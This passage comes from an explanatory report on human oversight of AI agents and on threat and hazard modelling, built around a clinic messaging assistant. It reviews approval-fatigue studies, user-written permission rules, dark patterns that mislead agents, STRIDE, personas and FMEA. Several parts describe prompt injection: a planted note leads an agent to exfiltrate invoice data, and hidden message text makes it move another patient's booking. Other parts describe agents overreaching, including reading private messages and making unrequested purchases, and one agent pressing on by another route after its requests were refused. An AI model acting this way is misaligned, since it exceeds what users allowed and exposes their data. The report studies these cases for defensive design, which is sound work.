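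Practitioners describe the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee wanted the constant prompts to stop because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". HAT-Lab suggests that practitioners may be less careful than they report.

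Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent, one that requests approval five times and one that requests it hundreds of times. The second puts more actions under review, but after so many requests its reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one.

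A rough calculation from Anthropic's figures suggests that filtering requests before human review helps catch dangerous ones, even if the filter makes mistakes. Suppose the filter sends the reviewer only a few requests and wrongly lets through a fifth of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous requests the filter does send, the overall catch rate is 0.8 × 0.17, or about 14%. A reviewer who sees every request catches 5% after answering 50 prompts. Even 14% is too low for human approval to be the main defence.

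### Rules written in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and personal data. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying travel insurance, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, announcing the trip publicly, buying a lounge pass and reading private messages.

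One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an AI reviewer that allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven examples of overreach, to the participant. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those with the AI reviewer. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the AI-reviewer group, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

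The main reason was the "ask" option, which participants chose for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and participants usually said yes when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. But participants could not know that in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose it.

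The reason the rule-writers approved so much is less clear. They approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Some of the gap might arise because "never" rules had already blocked the actions their writers disliked most. That cannot explain all of it, because the rule-writers let more overreach through even counting the actions their rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

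Some approvals may also have been sensible. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport to confirm the flight, including 88% of those asked about every action. Yan defines overreach by what the assigned task required, but a user may welcome a helpful extra. The comparison barely changes without that call, though. Approval rates are then 61% for rule-writers and 32% for people asked about every action.

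Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar among people recruited before then, but that analysis included only 16 rule-writers. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in protection.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Websites can use dark patterns to mislead an agent without hacking it. These are designs that push people towards choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 dark patterns on 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and, for eight others, watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. They could approve the agent's actions by letting the video continue or object by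 skipping it.

Supervision often helped. Participants avoided the pre-ticked box in 80% of supervised tasks, compared with 33% when they worked alone. For a question with confusing wording, the figures were 82% and 45%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. In one of the two that declined, a website falsely implied that users had to register, and avoidance fell from 40% to 25%.

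Much of the benefit may have come from Operator itself. In an earlier test without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and paused to ask for confirmation in the other five, which included the ticked box and the confusing question. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the supervisors added. While supervising, people also looked only at what the agent was doing and ignored the rest of the page, a problem that Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. One participant said of the products that the agent had not chosen, "I did not even see other ones." A nurse who sees only the assistant's proposed appointment could overlook a better one in the same way.

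### Designing a better permission prompt

These results raise the question of what a prompt should contain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless until one knows what happened earlier. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

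Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four prompt designs. The last design contained the same facts as the full log but put the user's original restriction at the top and combined the relevant steps into a statement of what the action would do.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
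| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Original restriction and combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Organising it around consequences may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement over the full log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also refused slightly more harmless requests and took twice as long as with the short description. A nurse with hundreds of drafts could not spend 33 seconds on each, which is another reason to show fewer prompts.

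The consequence statement can also fail if the software behind it misses a violation. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of violations. When they let it block actions directly, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs, and the agent completed 100 of 120 ordinary tasks, down from 104. Blocking seems better than asking the user when software can reliably recognise the violation.

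Current products often offer a poor choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could neither see into nor control. The experiments and interviews suggest several improvements:

- Block clearly forbidden actions automatically, and save prompts for cases that need a person's judgement.
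- State the consequence of the action, with the user's original instruction beside it and a quick way to check the evidence.
- Show whether the user can undo the action, since practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that this affects how carefully they look.
- Before a user chooses "ask", show examples of the prompts that will follow.
- Let users refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. One practitioner refused several requests and then watched the agent carry on by another route.
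- Do not turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule without asking, because they may reflect tiredness or a deadline.

For the clinic, this might mean that the software blocks any message containing another patient's records, without asking the nurse. The approval screen would show any cancellation next to the patient's own words. Routine confirmations could go out automatically if patients can easily correct them. The clinic would need to test whether nurses then catch more of the harmful drafts, since none of these experiments involved nurses at work.

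### How far the results carry over to real work

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is that participants had nothing at stake. Anthropic's testers were not protecting their own code, and Yan's participants were not spending their own money. People might be more careful when they could lose their job over a mistake. But real work also has deadlines, and one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described generating code under a three-hour deadline without reading any of it. It is therefore hard to know whether people are more or less careful in these experiments than they are at work.

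Recruitment creates similar uncertainty. Paid online participants have a reason to finish quickly, and volunteers who answer an advert about AI may be unusually interested in it. Neither group has a nurse's knowledge of which requests are normal. HAT-Lab's results suggest expertise may not help, but Li and colleagues say they do not know whether this applies to medicine.

Participants probably catch a larger share of harmful actions in these studies than they would at work, because the studies include so many. HAT-Lab had an attack in every task, half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were malicious, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach. After a few strange requests, participants may start to look for more. Anthropic's design, with one dangerous command per session, is closer to real use, and its catch rate was very low. However, the studies differ in too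 many other ways to attribute that low rate to the rarity of dangerous commands.

The rarity of harmful actions also affects how people respond to warnings. HAT-Lab's alert appeared in tasks that always contained an attack, so participants had little chance to learn to ignore it. Suppose instead that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, and a classifier has the error rates in Anthropic's earlier post. It would flag about eight of the harmful actions and 40 of the harmless ones. A person who received all of these alerts would find that five out of six were false alarms, and might well start ignoring them.

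For these reasons, the comparisons between designs are more useful than the catch rates. An organisation that needs its own catch rate has to measure it during real work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user notices. The clinic could do this with fake drafts, but the software would have to stop any approved fake from reaching a patient. If a nurse received one fake draft on each of 60 working days and caught half, the measured catch rate would be 50%, give or take about 13 percentage points.

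Such tests use some of the attention they measure, and nurses might learn to recognise the fake drafts. The clinic should also count how many genuine drafts the nurses reject, or it could mistake rejecting everything for careful review. It should examine the hourly target before blaming anyone for a low score. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing productivity targets that discourage careful review and rotating people between tasks before they tire.

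## Stakeholder analysis and threat modelling built around people

A test with planted drafts measures only the dangers that somebody thought to plant. Two methods help a team draw up a better list of dangers. Stakeholder analysis starts with the people a system could hurt, and threat modelling usually starts with the people who might attack or misuse it. The clinic needs both, partly because a patient's carer can also be a danger to the patient.

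### Who counts as a stakeholder

Edward Freeman introduced the term "stakeholder" to organisational science in 1984. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes a wide definition, which covers anyone who can affect an organisation's work or be affected by it, and a narrow one, which covers only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. Value-sensitive design uses a wide definition that includes every indirect stakeholder.

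Critics object that the category of indirect stakeholders is so broad that it can hide the people with the least power. Nearly everyone is an indirect stakeholder in a public chatbot, and a list of everyone doesn't help a designer. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about taking part in AI. They argue that people need to know about a system, and then have a real chance to refuse it, before they can shape it. For example, a patient who doesn't know that an AI system processes the clinic's messages hasn't reached the first stage.

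In its framework for anticipating harms from AI, *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses a more practical distinction between active stakeholders, who build, buy or operate a system, and passive stakeholders, who bear its consequences without contributing to it. For each passive stakeholder, the team can ask which active stakeholder could prevent the harm. If none could, the team has found a weakness before testing the system.

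### From a list of people to a test

The analysis has four steps:

1. List everyone who uses, runs or is affected by the system.
2. Record what each of them could lose, and what power they have to prevent it.
3. Look for conflicts, where helping one person would expose another.
4. Rewrite each worry as a weakness that somebody can test.

The table shows part of the result for the clinic assistant.

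| Stakeholder | What they could lose | Their power over the system | A weakness to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Their job, after approving a harmful draft | Can reject drafts but cannot change the hourly target | With 40 drafts waiting, the nurse approves a cancellation nobody requested |
| Practice manager | The clinic's reputation and budget | Sets the target and chooses the supplier | Wrong bookings could double without showing in the manager's weekly report |
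| Patient with an abusive partner | Safety and privacy | Can complain, but the partner may read the complaint | Anyone using the patient's email account can learn the time of the next appointment |
| Patient who cannot read well | Correct treatment, and privacy if a relative has to read the messages | Very little, especially if the complaint form is written | After receiving a reply, the patient cannot say when to come or whether to eat beforehand |
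| Carer | Time, and the ability to help | Depends on the patient's permission | The assistant answers carers whose permission the patient has withdrawn |
| Patient who telephones | Early appointments | Can complain to the receptionist | Callers wait longer for an appointment than people who write |

People with much to lose and little power deserve the most attention, because they are the least likely to complain to the clinic. The patient with the abusive partner and the patient who struggles to read are both unlikely to write to the supplier.

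The third step is harder because some needs conflict. A patient who cannot read well might want the assistant to leave spoken messages, but a partner in the same room could overhear them. A carer who manages a patient's appointments sends much the same messages as a partner who is trying to control the patient. Blocking everyone except the patient would stop the partner but also cut off the carer. The clinic might ask each patient, in person and alone, who may write on their behalf and how to reach them safely. That takes staff time, so the practice manager has to decide whether to pay for it.

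To be testable, a threat must state who is acting, what access they have and what result would count as failure. "The assistant may endanger vulnerable patients" is a fair worry, but it is too vague to test. For the abusive partner, the clinic could create a fictional patient record and give a tester the patient's name, date of birth and email account. The tester sends 20 differently worded questions about upcoming appointments, and any reply that gives a time or a reason for a visit is a failure.

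For the patient who cannot read well, the clinic could show typical replies to people with limited literacy and ask them to explain in their own words what they would do next. An adult literacy class or a receptionist who knows the patients would be a better way to recruit them than a poster. This is an ordinary user test, so the usual sample-size calculations apply, but they do not apply to the partner, who will keep rewording a question until the assistant answers.

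### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised the STRIDE threat-modelling method in 1999, and Microsoft adopted it in 2002. Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018), in *Threat Modeling*, call it the most mature of the 12 methods they survey. The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram showing the outside parties who deal with the system, the processes that handle data, the stores that keep it and the flows between them. The analyst then checks each part of the diagram against six types of threat, whose initials form the name STRIDE.

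| Type of threat | Meaning | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A partner writes as the patient |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Someone alters the calendar directly |
| Repudiation | Denying an action, truthfully or not | A nurse denies approving a cancellation, and the log shows only a shared login |
| Information disclosure | Giving information to someone with no right to it | A reply includes another patient's test results |
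| Denial of service | Using up what the service needs to run | Thousands of automated messages bury the urgent ones |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing something without permission to do it | Hidden text in a message makes the assistant move another patient's booking |

*Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) presents the common version, in which the analyst matches types of threat to kinds of element. Outside parties can spoof and repudiate. Processes face all six threats. Data flows and stores face tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and stores that serve as logs also face repudiation.

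Even a small system produces a long list. If the clinic's diagram has two outside parties, five processes, four data stores (one of them the log) and 12 flows, the analyst has 2 × 2 + 5 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 1 + 12 × 3 = 83 combinations to consider. Shevchenko and colleagues say the method's main problem is how rapidly this number grows. They also cite a study that found STRIDE had a moderately low rate of false positives (reported threats that are not real) and a moderately high rate of false negatives (real threats that analysts miss).

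An analyst can fill in every row and still miss the abusive partner. A password is the obvious defence against "spoofing", but the partner may know it or may be holding the patient's unlocked phone. The message then arrives from the right account with the right credentials. The diagram has one box labelled "patient" and doesn't show other people who might use the patient's account.

Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) reviewed popular threat-modelling tools in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* and found none that focused on AI. Researchers had adapted STRIDE to AI, but experts had to match threats to components by hand, and each evaluation covered a single case and involved no real users. Von der Assen and colleagues built a tool that recognises AI components in a diagram and suggests known attacks and defences from public catalogues. They then asked participants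 to recreate an expert threat model of a healthcare data platform, and concluded that the tool helped.

That is useful for finding attacks such as poisoned training data. It is less useful for the patient with the abusive partner, because the tool's final step estimates the organisation's financial losses from things like penalties and reputational damage. Harm to a patient would count only if it also cost the clinic money.

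### Security Cards and Persona non Grata

Researchers at the University of Washington designed Security Cards to help people think beyond a checklist. The pack has 42 cards in four groups: human impact (9 cards), the adversary's motivations (13), resources (11) and methods (9). Each card has a topic and a photograph on the front, and questions on the back to start discussion. A team reads cards from every group, sorts them by how relevant and risky each topic is for its system, and records the attacks that come to mind, without yet rejecting any for sounding unlikely.

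The pack covers the abusive partner surprisingly well. Its human impacts include "relationships" and "emotional well-being", its motivations include "desire or obsession", its resources include "inside knowledge", and its methods include "manipulation or coercion". Someone at the clinic who combined those cards might well think of a partner who knows the patient's date of birth. The team would still have to know, or find out, how such a person would behave, because the cards don't include that detail.

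With Persona non Grata, designers supply that detail by inventing one hostile user at a time. Designers have long used personas, descriptions of imaginary users based on data about real ones. Researchers at DePaul University adapted the idea to describe unwanted users. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) gives four steps, covering the character's motivations, goals, skills and misuse cases (the ways the character could abuse the system).

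Her example, "Mike", is a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority. When the authority turns him down for a job, he decides to take revenge by releasing sewage into parks and rivers while making it look like a malfunction. He knows the equipment and can get the right radios. His misuse cases include stealing a control computer, disabling the alarms and sending false commands to the pumps. Mike is based on Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court convicted over a real attack of this kind in Queensland in 2000.

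A persona for the clinic might be "Sam", the partner of a patient:

- **Motivation:** to control where the patient goes and whom the patient talks to.
- **Goals:** to learn about appointments and prevent some of them without the patient finding out.
- **Skills and access:** no technical skill, but Sam knows the patient's date of birth and can use the patient's phone.
- **Misuse cases:** asking the assistant, as the patient, what appointments are coming up; cancelling a counselling session; changing the contact number so that later replies go to Sam.

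Mead (2017), in *Advanced Threat Modeling (ATM)*, writes that a security vulnerability requires a flaw and an attacker who has both access to it and the ability to exploit it. Security teams often worry about skilled strangers, who must first gain access, but Sam already has access and needs almost no skill. Making attacks technically harder would barely affect Sam, whereas confirming a cancelled counselling session privately with the patient might stop the attack.

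### The Software Engineering Institute's comparison

In 2015 and 2016 the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the three methods. It recruited more than 250 people, including beginners in software and security, practitioners returning to study and working professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one of two test systems, an aircraft maintenance application and a drone. It then learned a second method and applied it to the other system. The published results cover 13 teams for STRIDE, 23 for Security Cards and 17 for Persona non Grata.

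| Method | Range of threats found | Agreement between teams |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Between the other two | Varied greatly |
| Security Cards | The most threat types | Varied substantially |
| Persona non Grata | The narrowest focus | The most consistent |

No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. This is the most important result for anyone planning to rely on a single workshop, because a team can follow its method properly and still miss most of them.

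One remedy is to have several teams work separately and combine their lists. If each team has a 40% chance of reporting a particular threat, the chance that at least one of three independent teams reports it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But Mead also reports that teams using some of the methods never found certain types of threat. When the chance is zero, adding teams that use the same method will not help, so it makes more sense to give the second team a different method.

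The study's main measure of success also favours conventional threats, because it counts how many of the threat types identified by professionals the teams found. Some methods produced many threats outside the professionals' list, and Mead notes that these could be false alarms or just unusual. A team that thought of someone like Sam when the professionals had not would have gained nothing on this measure. Shevchenko and colleagues write that Security Cards produce many false positives. That may be true, but part of that reputation could come from using an expert list as the standard.

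The comparison included no medical or AI systems, so its rankings may not hold for the clinic. The large variation between teams would probably appear there too, since it seems to come from differences in what members know.

A follow-up tested whether a crowd of beginners could identify a wider range of threats. In teams of three or four, 108 students wrote personas of people who might attack a group of drones. Several very different personas, including an angry engineer, a bored pilot and a famous hacker, attacked the same target, the drone that led the others. The researchers could therefore group the attacks by target, merge similar ones into new personas and remove duplicates. However, the study covered only one case, and Mead acknowledges that the students were not necessarily professionals.

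The institute also combined the methods into a hybrid. A team brainstorms with Security Cards, writes up the likely attackers as personas, discards those that are unlikely or have no realistic way in, and passes the remaining threats to a formal risk assessment. The brainstorming must include users or purchasers, developers and security experts. Other stakeholders are optional, which is a weakness for a system like the clinic's, because developers who have never met anyone like Sam could easily discard Sam as unlikely. A receptionist or a domestic-abuse adviser should take part when the team decides which personas to discard.

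The institute hoped the hybrid method would eliminate false positives and missed threats, but the evidence does not show that it does. After trying it on a small example, the researchers applied it to a medium-sized real project and adapted it to what the project managers wanted. According to Mead, they could not generalise from the result.

### Asking people what threatens them

All three methods rely on the team to imagine the threats, while participatory threat modelling asks the people at risk to identify them. Julia Slupska and colleagues proposed it in 2021, after holding community workshops for people whose experiences security research had often left out. Participants defined their own threats, discussed what security meant in their lives, and changed their devices or habits to protect themselves, so the workshops could help them directly even if no company changed a product.

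Researchers now use the broader term "human-centred threat modelling" for work that studies threats to people rather than to systems. It treats participants as the experts on their own risks, which may be physical, emotional or social as well as technical, whereas in STRIDE the expert is a security engineer working from a general catalogue. An earlier review by two of the same researchers, covering 78 papers, divides the work into the person's context, the threats they face, how they protect themselves, and reflection with them on what works.

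Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025), in *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, interviewed 23 researchers who do this work and found no fixed procedure. The interviewees shared a belief in long preparation, either by getting to know a community through local organisations and informal contact, or by buying the technology and seeing how it actually behaves. One warned against being a visitor who "parachutes in" with a problem that the community does not have.

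The wording of questions matters. One team talked with participants for half an hour about behaviour that concerned privacy, then asked what privacy meant to them and got almost no answer. Researchers learned more by asking about bad experiences, uncomfortable situations and things people disliked about a system. At the clinic, asking "Do you have any security concerns?" would probably reveal very little. If the nurse asks "Does anyone else read your messages?" when the patient is alone, the answer might reveal a relative who helps the patient read or a partner the patient is afraid of.

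People cannot report threats they don't know about. Some participants in one project didn't realise that their smart televisions were connected to the internet or could collect data about them. Asking directly about such a risk can lead participants to report it as a concern. Researchers also described a moral dilemma over whether to tell people about a threat they had not noticed, especially when there was no clear remedy. Usman and colleagues conclude that participants and researchers should collaborate, with participants contributing their experience and researchers contributing knowledge of risks that participants may not see. The clinic's patients, for example, could not be expected to know about prompt injection.

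Reaching the people most at risk is difficult too. Online adverts attracted bots and scammers, but asking people to prove their identity on camera felt intrusive. Some researchers spoke to proxies instead, such as case managers in place of migrants, or teachers and parents in place of children. A clinic could reasonably ask a domestic-abuse adviser about partners like Sam, since contacting the patients could endanger them. But a proxy knows only the cases that reached them, and a parent is a poor proxy for a child if the parent is part of the threat.

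The biggest weakness comes after the interviews, when findings need to reach the product teams who could act on them. Researchers told Usman and colleagues that this rarely happened. Students often led the projects and left after publishing. One researcher recommended gender-based matching in a paper and saw a major platform introduce a similar feature the following year, but could not tell whether the paper had influenced it. The field also has no standard way to report what happened after a study, so nobody can say how often this work makes people safer.

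One exception is Cornell Tech's Clinic to End Tech Abuse, which combines research with direct help for survivors of partner violence, so its findings can change the advice that later survivors receive. An organisation that models threats to its own users has a similar advantage, because the people who hear about a problem work for the organisation that can fix it.

The interviews also have limits. All 23 researchers worked in North America or Europe, many had links to the authors, and they described their own methods from memory. Usman and colleagues did not compare human-centred threat modelling with STRIDE on the same system, and there seems to be no study of it equivalent to the Software Engineering Institute's. The argument for asking people is based on the kind of threats this reveals, but nobody has yet measured how many it misses.

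### Simulated stakeholders

Finding and interviewing the right people takes months, so researchers have begun asking language models to play them. In *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, Asadi, Appiah and colleagues created 128 personas, including attackers and ordinary users, for models to act out in security scenarios. They describe this as ongoing work, and two other projects have published fuller results.

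*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes software that builds a network of simulated stakeholders. It starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator. A model playing each role names others who affect the system or are affected by it, and the process repeats with the new roles. The software merges near-duplicate roles, connects the roles and passes each role's list of risks to its neighbours to prompt further ideas.

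The software then ranks the risks by the position of the stakeholders who raised them. One version uses betweenness centrality, which measures how often a stakeholder lies on the shortest path between two others. A risk's score is the sum of these values for everyone who raised it. A school counsellor who provides the only link between parents and regulators would therefore add more to a risk's score than a developer in a group of ten who all talk to each other. The idea is that people who connect separate groups notice problems that neither group would see alone.

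For comparison, 45 AI practitioners had listed 244 risks of companion chatbots in eight workshops. The network and two simpler automated methods together matched only 108 of these (44%). The 136 they missed are a good reason to keep the human workshops. Experts rated the network's risks about 1.1 points more novel, on a five-point scale, than those from a single model. But the study scored only risks that matched one from the practitioners, so it could not show whether the network found real risks that all 45 people missed. One of the network's most "novel" risks, that users may come to rely on a chatbot at the expense of their social lives, was already in the research literature.

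A second experiment tested whether the simulation gives people a useful starting point. Forty frequent chatbot users, in eleven teams, explored the consequences of companion chatbots in three rounds, each building on the last. Five teams began with risks from the practitioners and six with risks from the network. The teams that began with the network's risks listed an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the other teams. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the difference came entirely from the later rounds.

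This suggests that simulated stakeholders can help real people think further ahead. But with so few teams, one or two talkative groups could account for much of the gap, and the experiment counted risks without assessing their quality. The teams that started from the practitioners' list found slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 per team versus 1.0). A clinic worried about someone like Sam might prefer that list, or use it alongside simulated stakeholders.

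In Tantalaki and colleagues' ECHO framework, GPT-4 lists stakeholders for a field and writes short scenarios in which an AI system is biased in a particular way. Readers then choose up to two harms that a given stakeholder would suffer, and the results go into a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each type of bias. In the trial, the readers were 251 students and ChatGPT.

The table for disease diagnosis looks plausible. When the system's model was too simple for the task, 80% of the answers for patients included worse health. When the system used a poor proxy for what it was meant to measure, 79% of the answers for patient groups included stereotyping. A developer could use such a table early on to identify which design decisions need attention. But the differences between biases were statistically significant at the 5% level for only one of the eight combinations of field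 and stakeholder. Some students also chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence.

The shortlist of stakeholders is more worrying. GPT-4 suggested many roles, and the researchers cut them to four for diagnosis: patients, marginalised patient groups, developers and healthcare institutions. That leaves out nurses, carers and partners. Every scenario also begins with a biased system, so the table has no place for a system that works correctly and tells Sam when the patient's appointment is, and adding more readers would not fix that.

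The case for simulation is mainly practical. It is quick, it gives a workshop something to react to, and it doesn't ask a survivor to relive anything. But a model's account of a frightened patient is a guess assembled from other people's writing. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated members of marginalised groups may be caricatures, and that the researchers who design the network can build in their own biases. They say organisations must not give the output to auditors or regulators as evidence from stakeholders, which would rule out using it that way in a legally required impact assessment. Tantalaki and colleagues are milder. They accept that models miss lived experience and that their students could not stand in for the people in the scenarios, and they recommend repeating the work with people who hold those roles. They also combined the students' answers with ChatGPT's, so their results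 do not show where the two disagreed.

The usefulness of a simulated stakeholder's answer depends largely on whether anyone can check it. If a simulated attacker suggests asking the assistant to read out a patient's appointments, the clinic can try it on a fictional record, so it hardly matters that the attacker was imaginary. But the clinic has no similar way to check a simulated patient's claim that a text message confirming each cancellation would make them feel safe, whereas a real patient might point out that their partner reads their texts.

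## Hazard analysis with FMEA and STPA

Safety engineers tend to start by asking how the work itself could go wrong, whether or not anyone intends it, while threat modelling starts with someone who might do harm. Researchers have applied two safety engineering methods to AI systems. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part and scores each possible failure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how people and software direct one another, and can find hazards even when no part has failed.

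### How FMEA scores a failure

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, first on military equipment, and hospitals took it up in the early 1990s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the standard procedure:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of a process.
2. For each one, list the failure modes, which are the ways it could go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
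4. Identify the cause and rate how likely it is to occur from 1 to 10.
5. Identify what would reveal the failure, and rate detectability from 1 (very likely to be noticed) to 10 (very unlikely).
6. Multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, and start with the failures that score highest.

Two of the clinic assistant's functions are sorting messages by urgency and drafting replies. Suppose the team rates one failure of each.

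| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant files an urgent message as routine | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| The assistant writes a reply in a cold tone | 3 | 9 | 8 | 216 |

Each rating is defensible. Misfiling is rare but could kill someone, while a cold tone is common and mostly annoying. Both are hard to notice, because nobody rereads the routine messages and few patients complain about tone. Yet the method gives the two failures equal priority, although a nurse would put misfiling first.

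### Why the product misleads

The ratings are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the size of the differences. Multiplying them treats a severity of 9 as three times worse than a severity of 3, when the scale only establishes that it is worse. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why this is invalid. On the hospital scale used in the study, an occurrence rating of 5 meant once every six months and a 9 meant once every three or four days, so the frequency rises about fiftyfold while the rating less than doubles.

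The numbers on the scale are also arbitrary. If its designers had labelled the two worst severity levels 20 and 30 instead of 9 and 10, the failures would still rank in the same order of severity. But the misfiled message would score 20 × 3 × 8 = 480, more than twice as much as the cold tone.

Small disagreements about severity can also distort the ranking. If one team member rates each failure one point more severe, the misfiled message rises from 216 to 240 and the cold tone from 216 to 288. The same one-point change adds three times as much to the score of the trivial failure, and ranks it first.

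The three ratings can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 distinct products, so many different failures get the same score. For example, 13 combinations give 216, including 6 × 6 × 6. Teams also use different thresholds. The review *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* lists hospital studies that classed failures as high-risk above 65, 150 and 212.5, though they did not all use the same scales. The hospital in *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* first addressed failures scoring above 300. The clinic's misfiled message would be a priority under the first three thresholds but would have to wait under the fourth.

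A sensible fix is to consider severity first. The clinic could start with every failure that might kill or seriously injure a patient, and use the other ratings only to order the failures within that group. The list of failure modes is still valuable even if the team never multiplies the ratings.

### Whether the ratings are accurate

Better arithmetic would not help if the ratings were wrong. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, and compared the results with three years of incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least monthly, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year.

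The reports are also incomplete, since staff do not report everything. Still, it is striking that groups of professionals who went through their own work step by step left out the possibility that a patient would not get the drug. The teams included 14 of the 70 people invited, and a clinic would probably also struggle to get busy staff to attend.

A clinic can measure some of the ratings instead of guessing them. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024) does this for a radiotherapy department where staff check each treatment plan twice. Suppose there are *N* errors and each check catches a share *c* of the errors present. The first check catches *Nc* errors, and the second catches the same share of the remaining errors, which is *N*(1 − *c*)*c*. Dividing the second count by the first gives 1 − *c*, so the two counts determine both *c* and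 *N*.

The first check caught eight errors in calculating the dose, and the second caught two more. That makes 1 − *c* equal to 2/8, so each check catches 75% of errors, and *N* is 8 ÷ 0.75, or about 11. One error probably got past both checks. The department had looked at 2,358 plans, so the error rate was about 0.5%. A published expert consensus had estimated 0.15%.

The clinic could have a second nurse recheck the same messages for misfiling, then use both nurses' results to estimate how many errors remain. This estimate assumes that the nurses are equally good at finding errors and that they miss different ones. If both overlook the same oddly worded messages, the estimate will be too low. The clinic also has to record how many messages it handled so that it can calculate a rate, since six misfiled messages are much more alarming in a batch of 600 than in 60,000. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026)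 make this point about AI incidents generally in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*.

### Attackers have no fixed rate of occurrence

Counting past incidents can't give a reliable occurrence rating for an attack. For example, the clinic has never seen a stranger's message make the assistant attach another patient's test results, so the team might rate this failure 1 for occurrence, with 9 for severity and 8 for detectability. The product is 72, a third of the score for a cold tone. If someone then posts a working version of the message online, occurrence might rise to 10 and the product to 720, though nothing at the clinic has changed.

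*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers may be able to tailor their attempts to a particular defence. That makes the detectability rating unstable as well. It makes more sense to use occurrence ratings only for accidents and cover deliberate attacks in the threat model.

### When every part works

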